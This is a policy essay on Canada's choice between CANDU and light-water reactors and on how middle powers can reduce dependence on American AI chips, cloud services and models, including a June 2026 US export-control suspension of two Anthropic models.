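The U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978 made full-scope safeguards a condition of nuclear exports to most countries without nuclear weapons and required the government to renegotiate existing agreements. Customers could therefore face new conditions on fuel for reactors they had already built, as India did at Tarapur.

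The Act's effect on sales is hard to measure. GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980) could not determine how much American policy had reduced exports. American companies had won 86% of reactor exports outside the communist countries in 1970–73 but less than half in 1974–79. Most of the second period came before the Act, and foreign manufacturers, some using American technology, were already competing hard. Canada had also adopted its own full-scope rule in 1976, so buyers could not avoid strict conditions by choosing a CANDU.

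European governments began building alternatives before the United States stopped taking new enrichment orders. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop enrichment centrifuges together through a company, Urenco. France founded Eurodif with several other countries in 1973, and its plant in the Rhône valley started production in 1979. The Soviet Union also sold enrichment to Western utilities. By 1990, according to Nuclear Engineering International, most utilities could choose among all four suppliers.

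The American enrichment plants lost business quickly. GAO found them running at about 40% of capacity in the early 1980s. According to an internal NRC memo from around 1979, foreign customers were leaving just as the plants began taking new orders again, although some had cancelled or delayed their reactors. By 1984 the Department of Energy was guaranteeing a ceiling price for ten years to slow the decline, according to GAO's *The U.S. Uranium Enrichment Services Program* (1984). *Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* (1986), a law review article, argues that the U.S. government's own policies had hastened the end of its monopoly.

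Europeans paid more for enrichment that did not depend on the United States. In 1989 GAO reported that Urenco charged its partners $178 per SWU and Eurodif charged its partners $193, while the Department of Energy charged $117. A large light-water station needs about 169,000 SWU per gigawatt-year, so the partners paid roughly $10 million to $13 million extra per gigawatt-year, or 0.12 to 0.15 cents per kilowatt-hour. This was a modest price for fuel that Washington could not withhold, and the partners did not have to develop a different reactor to get it.

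Countries that shared an enrichment plant still had to trust one another. Iran bought into Eurodif in the 1970s but never received any enriched uranium from it. For most countries, though, competition among suppliers had removed much of the original reason to buy a CANDU. The risk of depending on one supplier has since returned. E&E News' *Nuclear fuel crisis could foil industry’s US revival* describes Russia's near-monopoly on the more highly enriched fuel that many new reactor designs need.

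### Market shares

By Bratt's count, American companies had supplied 43 of the 62 exported power reactors in operation in 1997, or 69%. France had supplied eight (13%), Canada seven (11%) and Germany four (6%). The count leaves out other exporters, most importantly the Soviet Union, which had supplied about 20 reactors then running in Eastern Europe and Finland. Including those would lower Canada's share to less than 9%. Canada had five more reactors under construction abroad.

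Light-water designs also dominate recent orders. Works in Progress lists 24 orders for Russia's VVER-1200, 18 for Westinghouse's AP1000, 12 for South Korea's American-derived APR-1400 and eight for the European Pressurised Reactor.

In the mid-2020s the world had about 440 power reactors. Roughly 370 of them, or 84%, were light-water reactors, and fewer than 50 used heavy water. Nearly four-fifths of the heavy-water reactors were in Canada and India.

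## Keeping the design alive after the last domestic order

No Canadian utility has opened a large reactor since 1993, when Darlington's fourth unit entered service. A design can survive a gap that long only if someone keeps paying to maintain it. Engineers have to revise it as safety rules change and old components go out of production. They also have to teach their successors what the drawings leave out, since an engineer who was 30 in 1993 is now past 60. Suppliers have to keep their machines, skilled staff and nuclear quality certificates, which is hard to justify without customers. New orders normally cover these costs. When there are no orders, the design's owner has to cover the costs itself or find other work for the same people.

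Foreign orders kept AECL's designers busy until the Qinshan reactors started up in 2002 and 2003. By then AECL was working on a cheaper reactor to attract the next buyers.

### The Advanced CANDU

AECL designed the Advanced CANDU Reactor at about 700 megawatts and later enlarged it to about 1,200. The design kept heavy water as the moderator but used ordinary water as the coolant. In the first version, engineers moved the fuel channels closer together, from 28.6 centimetres apart to 22. Each channel took up about 40% less area, so the reactor could be smaller and needed far less heavy water. The engineers also intended the changes to make the void coefficient slightly negative, so that losing coolant would weaken the chain reaction.

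Natural uranium could not sustain a chain reaction in this arrangement, because the ordinary water absorbed too many neutrons. AECL therefore chose fuel enriched to about 2.1%, with a burnup of about 20 gigawatt-days per tonne. With 0.25% tails, each kilogram would take about 2.1 SWU to enrich. At that rate, a gigawatt-year of electricity would take about 116,000 SWU, more than two-thirds of what a typical light-water reactor needs. A buyer would have taken the risk of a new Canadian design and still depended on foreign enrichment.

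The American utility Dominion considered the reactor for its North Anna site in Virginia, but switched to a General Electric design in 2005 because licensing the Canadian one would take too long. Ontario was the last serious prospect. AECL, Westinghouse and the French company Areva bid to build two reactors at Darlington, but the province suspended the competition in June 2009. Only AECL had accepted Ontario's terms on who would pay for overruns. The *Toronto Star* reported that AECL's bid was $26 billion for two 1,200-megawatt reactors, or about $10,800 per kilowatt. Ontario also cited doubts about AECL's future, since Ottawa had announced a month earlier that it wanted private investors for the reactor business.

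Giving up natural uranium probably did not cause the failure by itself. Part of the high price covered the risk of cost overruns, and AECL had no finished Advanced CANDU to show buyers. The Enhanced CANDU 6, an update of the older export model that still used natural uranium, found no buyer in those years either. But AECL had spent years developing a reactor that lacked CANDU's clearest advantage, and it received no orders for it.

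### Selling the builder and keeping the design

In 2011 the Montreal engineering company SNC-Lavalin bought AECL's reactor business for C$15 million, plus royalties on future work. Ottawa promised up to C$75 million towards finishing the Enhanced CANDU 6. The price was low partly because AECL kept the intellectual property, which it still owns for the Crown. SNC-Lavalin, now called AtkinsRéalis, holds the exclusive licence.

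Under this arrangement, a foreign company cannot acquire CANDU by buying AtkinsRéalis. But the government no longer employs the people who could build a CANDU, and AtkinsRéalis has less reason to invest its own money in a design it does not own. Ottawa therefore still pays for much of the development. In March 2025 it offered a C$304 million loan to cover up to half the cost of completing the design of the Monark, the company's new large CANDU (Reevely, 2025). This implies a total cost of at least C$608 million.

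Refurbishment provided most of the industry's other work. In 2015 Ontario approved a programme to refurbish ten reactors at Darlington and Bruce, which the World Nuclear Association puts at C$26 billion. Ontario Power Generation (OPG), which owns Darlington, reported spending about 96% of its refurbishment budget within the province (OPG 2024). Factories made pressure tubes and other reactor parts in quantity again, and crews learned to take a CANDU core apart and rebuild it.

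Those crews had no chance to license a new reactor or pour its foundations. In 2018, Canada also closed its NRU research reactor, which had tested CANDU fuel and materials for decades, and Natural Resources Canada is still only considering a large replacement. AtkinsRéalis had to persuade politicians that the design had a future. Gary Rose, who ran its Canadian nuclear business, told Reevely (2024), in *Canada's two nuclear powers battle to build nuclear power*, that federal and provincial leaders first responded, "Oh, I thought Candu was old technology."

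### An American reactor at Darlington

In December 2021 OPG chose the BWRX-300 for Ontario's next reactor rather than a CANDU. The BWRX-300 is a 300-megawatt boiling-water reactor from GE Vernova Hitachi, an American-Japanese company. It is a small modular reactor, a type that manufacturers hope to make cheaper by building many identical units. All three small reactors on OPG's shortlist needed enriched fuel. According to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Decision by the Commission to authorize Ontario Power Generation Inc. to construct* (2025), OPG applied in October 2022 to build the first unit. The commission approved it in April 2025.

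OPG plans four units beside the Darlington station. At the rate for typical light-water fuel, they would need about 200,000 SWU a year at full power. That is an eighth of what a light-water fleet would need to match Canada's whole nuclear output. Natural Resources Canada calls the imports modest and notes that European and American companies have already contracted to supply some of the enrichment and fuel fabrication.

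The Government of Canada reports that more than 80% of spending on the project goes to Canadian companies, so choosing a foreign design has not prevented them from doing most of the work. Federal and provincial funds have also committed C$3 billion in return for part ownership. However, the Canadian companies depend on GE Vernova Hitachi for the engineering, and the project has had problems with that part of the work.

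On 10 November 2026 OPG announced that the first unit would miss its October 2030 start date and exceed its C$7.7 billion budget. It attributed this to GE Vernova Hitachi's continuing engineering work on a reactor nobody had built before. OPG gave no new date or cost and expects to finish its review by mid-2027. A production forecast in its filings suggested a delay of at least a year, according to *Ottawa stands by Darlington small modular reactor amid delays and rising costs* (2026), a *Globe and Mail* report reprinted by nuclear-news. GE Vernova Hitachi replied that procurement, construction, inflation and geopolitical risks had also contributed. The federal energy minister, Tim Hodgson, called such setbacks "a reality in all first-of-a-kind projects".

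The project was already expensive. The budget for all four units was C$20.9 billion, or about $17,400 per kilowatt, and the first unit was to cost $25,700 per kilowatt.

*OPG Acknowledges the West's First SMR is Behind Schedule* (Keefer, 2026) treats the delay as a problem of dependence. GE Vernova Hitachi has lost senior engineers and is also preparing a reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, which received a construction permit in September. In March the American and Japanese governments advanced plans to invest up to US$40 billion in about ten more BWRX-300s in Tennessee and Alabama. Ontario is competing with the company's American customers for the same engineers, and those customers will benefit from corrections that Ontario pays for.

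Keefer, a prominent supporter of CANDU, uses Darlington as a warning against buying the AP1000, Westinghouse's large reactor. His point about scarce engineers is good. But OPG's main problem was starting construction before the design was complete. The AP1000's design is complete and the Monark's is not, so on that point Darlington is a better argument for the AP1000 than against it.

The delay has already affected another province. Saskatchewan had picked the BWRX-300 to learn from Ontario, and planned a final investment decision for 2029. Jeremy Harrison, the minister responsible for its power utility, has dropped that date and wants to know Darlington's full cost first (King, 2026, *Saskatchewan delays decision on small nuclear reactor amid reports of cost overruns*). The utility is also considering a large reactor for the same site.

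### The Monark and the AP1000

For large reactors, Canadian provinces are mainly weighing two designs. Frank (2026), in *Make decisions about Canada's nuclear buildout in daylight*, compares them for Clean Prosperity, a Canadian climate-policy group. The main differences are these:

| | CANDU Monark | Westinghouse AP1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Output, megawatts | 925 | 1,100 |
| Readiness | Final design expected by 2030 | Six reactors operating |
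| Fuel | Natural uranium | Enriched uranium |
| Supply chain | Largely Canadian | Largely foreign |
| Owner of the design | Canadian government | Westinghouse, which two Canadian companies own |

AtkinsRéalis introduced the Monark, a 1,000-megawatt reactor, in November 2023. It draws on a long record of operating CANDUs, but its first buyer will still face the risks of a new design. Earlier buyers of the AP1000 have already paid to work through those problems. The two AP1000s at the Vogtle station in Georgia cost US$36 billion, or about C$26 billion each, and raised the utility's rates by nearly 24%, according to *Canada's big nuclear gamble* (2026), an essay critical of the federal plans.

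Westinghouse's owners expect later AP1000s to cost much less. World Nuclear News' *Cameco announces IPO plan for Westinghouse* (2026) gives estimates from Cameco, the uranium company that owns 49% of Westinghouse. Reactors built soon would take about 66 months each and cost US$20 billion to US$26 billion, apparently for a pair and before interest. That would be US$9,100 to US$11,800 per kilowatt. After ten reactors, if utilities order at least two more a year, a pair would cost US$14 billion to US$17 billion, and construction would be 20 to 30% faster.

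The history of French reactor costs is a reason to doubt savings that large. Still, the estimates point to the AP1000's greatest advantage, which is another example of the lock-in Cowan described. Cameco lists 91 potential AP1000s worldwide, so a Canadian buyer could benefit from lessons learned in the United States or Poland. Most Monark orders would probably have to come from Canada, at least at first, so Canadian customers would pay for most of the learning.

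CANDU's supporters can answer that Ontario already has much of the experience it needs. In *The Case for CANDU*, the campaign group Canadians for Nuclear Energy argues that the refurbishments offer "a smooth onramp to new builds", according to World Nuclear News' *Ontario urged to 'seize the moment' for new nuclear*. Operators, inspectors and parts suppliers know CANDUs well. A second type of large reactor would need different fuel, training and waste storage, and federal officials have warned that mixed fleets often cost more. The savings from keeping to one reactor type are plausible, but they apply more to operating a station than to building the first one.

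Cost comparisons are inconclusive. King cites a study by a University of New Brunswick research centre that put the cost of electricity at $120 per megawatt-hour for the AP1000, the lowest of the designs it examined, and $206 for small modular reactors, with CANDU in between. Westinghouse commissioned the study, and nobody will know what a Monark costs until its design is further along.

The Monark has a clear advantage on fuel because it uses natural uranium, which needs no enrichment. Ten AP1000s in Canada would need about 1.9 million SWU a year at full power, more than a light-water fleet would have needed to match the country's entire nuclear output in 2025. The supply risk is smaller than it was in the 1960s, because European companies also sell enrichment and light-water fuel is compact enough for a utility to store several years' supply. New Monarks, however, would need heavy water,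 which Canada no longer makes.

Choosing an AP1000 over a CANDU may make little difference to local jobs. Grant Isaac, Cameco's president, says an AP1000 built in Canada would "probably" use as much Canadian work as a CANDU. Westinghouse has opened an engineering office in Kitchener, Ontario, and signed agreements with Canadian suppliers. The BWRX-300 project makes Isaac's claim believable for construction and manufacturing. But if a utility needed to change the AP1000's design 30 years later, the people best able to do it would probably still be in Pennsylvania.

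### Whether Canadian ownership is enough

The investment company Brookfield bought Westinghouse out of bankruptcy in 2018. Since 2023, Brookfield has owned 51% of Westinghouse and Cameco has owned the rest. In *What makes a nuclear reactor Canadian?*, Isaac told Reevely (2026) that a reactor already licensed, running and owned by Canadian companies was "a pretty powerful example of Canada's nuclear energy strategy".

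There is a serious case that ownership matters more than where a design originated. The owners choose the managers, decide where to invest and collect the profits. If utilities build even a third of the 91 reactors on Cameco's list, Canadian shareholders will earn money from about 30 sales. CANDU is entirely Canadian, but Canada has not completed the sale of a new one since 1996. A country can also gain influence over a technology by buying the company that makes it, which takes less time than inventing a rival. Brookfield and Cameco paid about US$8 billion for a business whose technology is in 57% of the world's operating reactors.

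Canadian officials were less confident about how much control this gives Canada. In a summer 2025 briefing note for Hodgson, they wrote that Washington considers Westinghouse "a key U.S. strategic asset regardless of its ownership structure". They added that most of the company's supply chain and technical knowledge remained in the United States, and that exporting its technology still required American approval. Westinghouse replied that licensing its intellectual property to foreign customers gives them "operational autonomy". Reevely (2025) obtained the note under Canada's access-to-information law and reported on it in *U.S. sees Canadian-controlled nuclear giant Westinghouse as its own strategic asset*.

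Washington has since acquired a financial interest as well. In late 2025 Westinghouse and its owners agreed to give the American government a share of the company's cash distributions, and potentially 20% of the company, in return for help building more reactors. In June 2026 the Trump administration also conditionally committed to lend US$17.5 billion. Westinghouse filed confidentially for a stock market listing the next month.

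A 20% stake in Westinghouse would not by itself put Americans in control. If Brookfield and Cameco gave up that share in proportion to their holdings, they would keep about 41% and 39%. A public share sale could reduce those holdings further. But Washington's main power over the company comes from American export law, which applies to the technology whoever owns it, as South Korea learned when Westinghouse disputed its reactor exports.

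So the design's origin matters more than its ownership to a country that wants to avoid needing American permission, though ownership matters more for earning money from reactors. A dispute with the United States would not necessarily shut down a finished AP1000, as India kept its American reactors at Tarapur running by finding fuel elsewhere. But a Canadian utility could have trouble getting parts, engineering help or fuel assemblies, and Westinghouse's Canadian ownership would not override an American export ban.

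### The federal strategy of June 2026

The nuclear strategy that Hodgson released on 22 June favours CANDU without excluding its rivals. Natural Resources Canada committed to the following:

- With industry, it will have a modernised and cost-competitive CANDU design ready by 2030.
- It will support up to ten new large reactors. It wants construction of two to have started by 2035, and another five to be at least in planning by 2040.
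- By 2032 it will secure fuel supplies for every reactor in Canada, including enrichment from allied countries.
- It will review how the government manages the intellectual property it owns, which includes CANDU.

The provinces choose their own reactors, so Ottawa cannot require any of them to buy a Monark, but it can influence them with money. Federal funding will generally favour a small number of designs, and a draft financing policy is due by April 2027. Ottawa also expects any province that picks foreign technology to plan for restrictions on exports, fuel fabrication and operating support. Whatever the provinces choose, it promises to preserve "the sovereign capacity to independently build, operate, and decommission reactors".

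That promise will be hard to keep if no province orders a CANDU, because refurbishment will eventually end. The schedule is also tight. If AtkinsRéalis finishes the Monark design in 2030 and federal regulators meet their two-year target for reviewing a project, a utility would have about three years to start construction before the 2035 deadline. Any serious delay to the design would use up that time. Still, *Canada's big nuclear gamble* goes a little too far in arguing that the strategy implicitly relies on foreign designs because the Monark is unfinished.

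The government has not ruled out enriching uranium in Canada. It says the case for doing so would be stronger if the country built many more non-CANDU reactors. Canada could therefore consider building an enrichment plant, which it avoided in the 1950s by choosing natural uranium.

The strategy also supports two CANDU models. The Monark is the main candidate for large stations in Canada, while Ottawa promotes the smaller Enhanced CANDU 6, which produces about 700 megawatts, to countries with smaller grids. Offering both makes commercial sense, but it divides a small group of engineers between two designs. It also weakens the export benefit of building Monarks at home, since a foreign buyer of the smaller model would have no recently built example to visit.

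### American licensing and the decisions still open

Two days after the strategy came out, AtkinsRéalis (2026) notified the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that it intended to seek a licence for the Enhanced CANDU 6. The notice begins formal pre-application discussions. According to World Nuclear News' *AtkinsRéalis kicks off US licensing for CANDU technology* (2026), the company wants the regulator to certify the design, which would approve it independently of any particular site. AtkinsRéalis is also talking to American utilities, state governments and data-centre operators, but none has ordered a reactor.

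The company's main argument to Americans is that a CANDU would reduce their reliance on foreign enrichment. In the 1960s, the design appealed to Canada because it avoided reliance on American enrichment. American certification would help CANDU's reputation abroad, but the process could be long because American rules developed around light-water reactors. AECL had already lost its one American prospect for the Advanced CANDU because licensing was slow.

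By early December 2026 no province had chosen between the Monark and the AP1000. Energy Alberta, which proposes to build a station near Peace River, Alberta, named only the Monark when it began its federal assessment in April 2025. It signed an agreement with Westinghouse that October, and its revised plan includes both reactors, according to its *Peace River Nuclear Power Project* (2026). Energy Alberta describes both as Canadian-owned.

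Ontario's choice matters most because of the size of its plans. OPG is studying up to 10,000 megawatts at Wesleyville, east of Toronto, and its candidates include the Monark, the AP1000, the BWRX-300 and a French reactor, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Agreement signed to bring “world’s largest nuclear station” to Port Hope, Ontario*. Bruce Power wants to add up to 4,800 megawatts at its Bruce site. World Nuclear News' *Milestone submissions for Bruce C project* (2026) reports that the company filed its impact statement and applied for a licence to prepare the site in late November. It has not announced a design.

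Early work at Bruce, including the choice of technology, is due to continue until about 2030, according to World Nuclear News' *Funding boost for Bruce C pre-development work*. A late decision would help the Monark, because AtkinsRéalis should have finished the design by then. It would also give Westinghouse several more years to build AP1000s elsewhere and show whether they are getting cheaper.

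## What a sovereign AI stack depends on

Canadian companies own Westinghouse, but they still need American approval to export its reactor technology. American export controls also cover the chips that run most of the world's AI, and in June 2026 the US government used those controls to cut off access to two AI models.

An AI model consists mainly of weights, the numbers its developer sets during training. Anyone who has the weights and suitable chips can run the model. Developers of closed models, including the most capable American ones, keep the weights and run the models for customers over the internet, so they can end access within minutes. Developers of open-weight models let people download the weights, and nobody can take those copies back. Chips already in a data centre also keep working if their maker stops selling more. A foreign government can therefore harm a country much faster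 if the country relies on a hosted service than if it has its own copy of the weights and its own chips.

### The layers, from chips to applications

The American company Nvidia dominates the sale of advanced AI chips. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced of these machines. South Korean firms make much of the fast memory the chips need. Chatham House, a British research institute, considers ASML a source of leverage for the Netherlands. But the US government can block sales of the finished chips, and its rules also cover some foreign equipment made with American technology.

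A ban on new chips would harm a country gradually, over several years. Nvidia says its new Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation, Blackwell. A country limited to Blackwells would need more than five times the electricity to do the same work, and it could not replace chips that failed. A ban on lithography machines takes effect even more slowly, but its effects last longer. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that because of such restrictions, China's leading chipmaker fits half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, and it expects the gap to last until at least 2030.

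A country's data centres can belong to foreign companies, as most of Canada's do. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025), a proposal for mid-sized economies to work together, measures computing capacity in units of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. It puts the United States at 1,079,000 in October 2025, China at 231,000 and the rest of the G7 at 79,000 combined. These totals must leave out a lot of capacity, since Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips in 2025 alone, but the other G7 countries are clearly far behind.

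Electricity is the layer of the stack that foreign governments are least able to withhold, though a power cut would stop a data centre once its backup supply ran out. Chatham House thinks energy may give middle powers their greatest leverage, because it could be the main limit on AI by 2030, even in the United States. The difficulty is building quickly enough, since Canada expects to have to double its electricity infrastructure by 2050.

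Cloud software assigns work to the machines in a data centre and stores customers' files. Chatham House finds that most countries depend almost entirely on American providers, mainly Microsoft, Google and Amazon. If Washington barred those companies from serving a country, users there could lose their applications and files the same day, even if the machines were nearby. Moving to another provider could take months, because each company uses its own data formats and programming interfaces.

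Data is easier to protect, since a hospital or ministry can keep a copy in Canada. Canada's problem is partly that its companies store sensitive data in foreign jurisdictions and partly that Canadians cannot easily use the data they have. The federal government is spending C$100 million to link health datasets and another C$100 million to extend a hospital data platform to five more provinces.

American and Chinese developers make most of the leading models. If a country loses access to a closed model, it can immediately no longer use it. An open-weight model keeps running, but it gradually falls behind, and its developer may decide not to publish the next one. Chatham House still judges relying on foreign open models significantly better than relying on foreign closed ones.

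Middle powers have more companies of their own in applications, such as programs that read medical scans, than in any other layer of the AI stack. An application that works with only one closed model fails when that model goes offline. If its designers have tested it with a second model, they may be able to switch within hours.

### The suspension of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

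Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, according to Mayer Brown's legal analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, that it disagreed with the order but would comply.

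The letter gave no details of the security concern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said that several less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws that the researchers had found with Fable 5. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, although it added that government testers had also judged its safeguards extremely strong.

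The order rested on two legal grounds. One was a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign person.

The department also treated remote use of a model as an export. When someone abroad sends a question to a model and receives an answer, the weights stay on the developer's computers, and according to Harvard Law Review, whether the developer has exported anything is unsettled. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers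 thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter that let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. In it he credited Anthropic with "significant progress" in its talks with the government (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). By then OpenAI had also agreed, at the government's request, to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

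Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. The company had trained a new filter to block the reported technique. It also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models for testing, prompt warnings about serious safeguard bypasses, and computing capacity for joint research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick attributing the withdrawal to a new evaluation of "diversion risks". That reasoning leaves the government free to claim the same power over a later model.

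Users lost Fable 5 for about 19 days. Axios reported that the loss had stunted allies' cyber capabilities, but the models had been released only three days earlier, too recently for anyone to depend heavily on them, and older models remained available. The episode is much better evidence of how quickly access can end than of lasting harm.

It also suggests that being an ally offers little protection. In *The Moonshot*, an essay on what it would take for middle powers to build their own leading model, Anton Leicht (2026) argues that Washington acted for domestic reasons and did not seriously consider the effect on its allies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). This fits Leicht's account, since such a review would have been the natural time for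 diplomats to object.

### What middle powers are building

*Middle power AI agency* (2026), a study by the American research institute Brookings, surveys the main projects in Asia and Europe. The Canadian government sets out its plans in *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026).

| Programme | What it is building | What it still imports |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | A public supercomputer by 2031 and large Canadian-controlled data centres | AI chips and most cloud services |
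| Noetra, Japan | Models for robots and industry, on about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips | The chips |
| Sovereign AI Foundation Model project, South Korea | General-purpose models from competing Korean groups | AI processors |
| Mistral, France | Models, and computing services within Europe | Nvidia chips, with financing and customers from Microsoft |
| EU gigafactories | Up to seven very large computing sites | AI chips |

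Canada calls its approach "build-partner-buy". It will build key capabilities at home where it can, and otherwise work with allies or buy what is on the market. Its strategy calls for infrastructure under Canadian control and law, so that no other government can cut off access. Canada also acknowledges in the strategy that factories abroad make almost all AI processors. The planned data centres would therefore protect Canada against losing a foreign cloud service, but the country would still need American permission to expand them or replace old chips.

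The government and its private partners have proposed 850 megawatts of capacity by 2030. That is about 15% of the strategy's forecast of 5,500 megawatts of demand from Canada's commercial users, and large foreign cloud companies would supply much of the rest. Leicht estimates that a gigawatt of capacity holds 500,000 to 600,000 Blackwell chips and costs US$46 billion to US$60 billion to build and equip. At that rate, 850 megawatts would take at least 425,000 chips and roughly US$40 billion to US$50 billion. Ottawa has so far committed a little over C$2 billion to AI computing, so the plan depends on private investors and, above all, on Nvidia's willingness and freedom to sell.

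Noetra has 44 investors and wants to use what Japanese manufacturers know about factories and machines. Companies can train a shared model without sending their raw data out of the plant, which makes it easier for competitors to cooperate. Brookings concludes that these strengths give Japan "leverage, not compute sovereignty", since the cluster will still depend on American chips.

South Korea has come further with models. Epoch AI's list of notable models for 2025 included eight from South Korea, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Eight is a strong result for a country of its size, though the Korean models are not as good as the best American and Chinese ones. South Korea also makes memory that Nvidia needs, so South Korea and the United States depend on each other for hardware.

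The European Union's programme has the largest budget of these, but the EU has been slow to spend it. It announced the gigafactories in February 2025 and opened the tender on 30 July 2026. Governments are offering up to €10 billion and hope to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. The total, about US$35 billion over several years, is 5% of what Brookings expects five American technology companies to invest in 2026 alone. Brookings blames much of the delay on member states competing over where the sites will go and which companies will benefit.

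### Huawei's separate line of chips

All five programmes need foreign chips, and only China is making a large-scale attempt to replace Nvidia's. Its leading designer, Huawei, is still a long way behind. Epoch AI estimates that the newest version of Huawei's Ascend 950 does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The production estimates for 2026 are as follows:

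| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, millions | 1.5 | 5.9 |
| Computing power, millions of H100 equivalents | 0.88 | 23 |

Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the favourable end of Epoch AI's range, it is only 6%. These figures measure the chips' theoretical performance, and Huawei's less mature software probably widens the gap in practice.

Even this output has depended on foreign parts. When engineers took apart Huawei's best chip of 2025, they found processors made by TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled these parts, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

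Huawei makes up for some of this by connecting more chips. One of its systems links 384, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. But the overall shortage still limits its data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. Using satellite images and public sources, Cottier and Bye (2026) calculate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that this is roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

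Middle powers could not buy many of these chips anyway. In September 2026 Huawei shelved its plans to sell them worldwide because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). China's open-weight models are a more practical alternative to American supply. Brookings describes the best of them as close to the most capable models in existence, and a country can run them on any suitable chips it already has.

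### Align, choose layers or build together

Middle powers can commit to one superpower in return for favourable access. Chatham House's example is the United Arab Emirates, which used its money and energy to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, a huge American data-centre project. Alignment is quick and gives a country the best technology, but it depends on one government staying friendly. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Most of the economic benefit probably comes from this adaptation, but a country that adopts American models widely has more to lose if they go offline.

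Washington may also want its partners to stay out of competing initiatives. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported on in August 2026. The draft warned members of Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure AI supply chains, against joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. Reuters could not determine whether the department would send it. If it did, countries might find it hard to stay in the group while building an alternative with each other.

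Brookings prefers what it calls modular sovereignty, in which countries secure the layers that matter most to them and accept dependence in the rest. It proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and similar systems, where buyers may care more about who controls a product than about its price. They would buy from one another, stockpile chips together and keep open-weight models ready in case they lost access to closed ones. Chatham House calls a similar approach hedging and warns that making systems from several suppliers work together takes considerable expertise.

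A country can also try to become indispensable in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has with ASML, but it then has to keep the company that gives it that position. Britain let Google buy the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for around $500 million, which Chatham House now counts as a major strategic loss.

Securing even selected layers would be expensive. Brookings estimates that a credible joint effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national funds could provide only tens of billions.

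That is not far from the price of the most ambitious proposal, a frontier model that middle powers would build and own together. Leicht puts it at about $500 billion over four years and warns that his numbers could be well off. His main items are these:

| Item | US$ billions |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Blackwell-class chips, installed in data centres | 275–300 |
| Electricity subsidies, payments to host regions and other measures to keep public support | 80 |
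| Staff | 65 |
| Computing power rented until the data centres open | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents that write code | 3 |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Noetra's planned cluster has less than 1% as many chips, although its chips are more powerful. Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia and run the project like a private company, with governments providing most of the money and owning the result. He thinks the project might deploy a frontier model within two years of launching.

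The money may be easier to find than the chips. Leicht expects that a US government willing to restrict models would also restrict the chips needed to build rivals. He proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold ASML's machines and Asian memory, which would give Nvidia a strong reason to lobby Washington on the coalition's behalf. But he doubts that South Korea or Japan would reliably join, because both rely on the United States for security. Without South Korea, the coalition could not threaten to withhold memory and would have to rely mainly on ASML. The project would also need American coding agents at the start, and their makers or Washington could withhold them.

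Leicht rejects a cheaper national model, kept a few months behind the frontier, as a route to sovereignty. If Washington keeps the best models to itself, he argues, a slightly older one will not protect anyone, and if Washington shares them, importing is cheaper. His argument is persuasive if the best models bring a decisive military or economic advantage, but weaker for an interruption like the one in June, when a hospital or bank would have needed an adequate model for 19 days. He accepts that national models behind the frontier have uses, such as working with confidential data, and that governments should encourage companies to make them.

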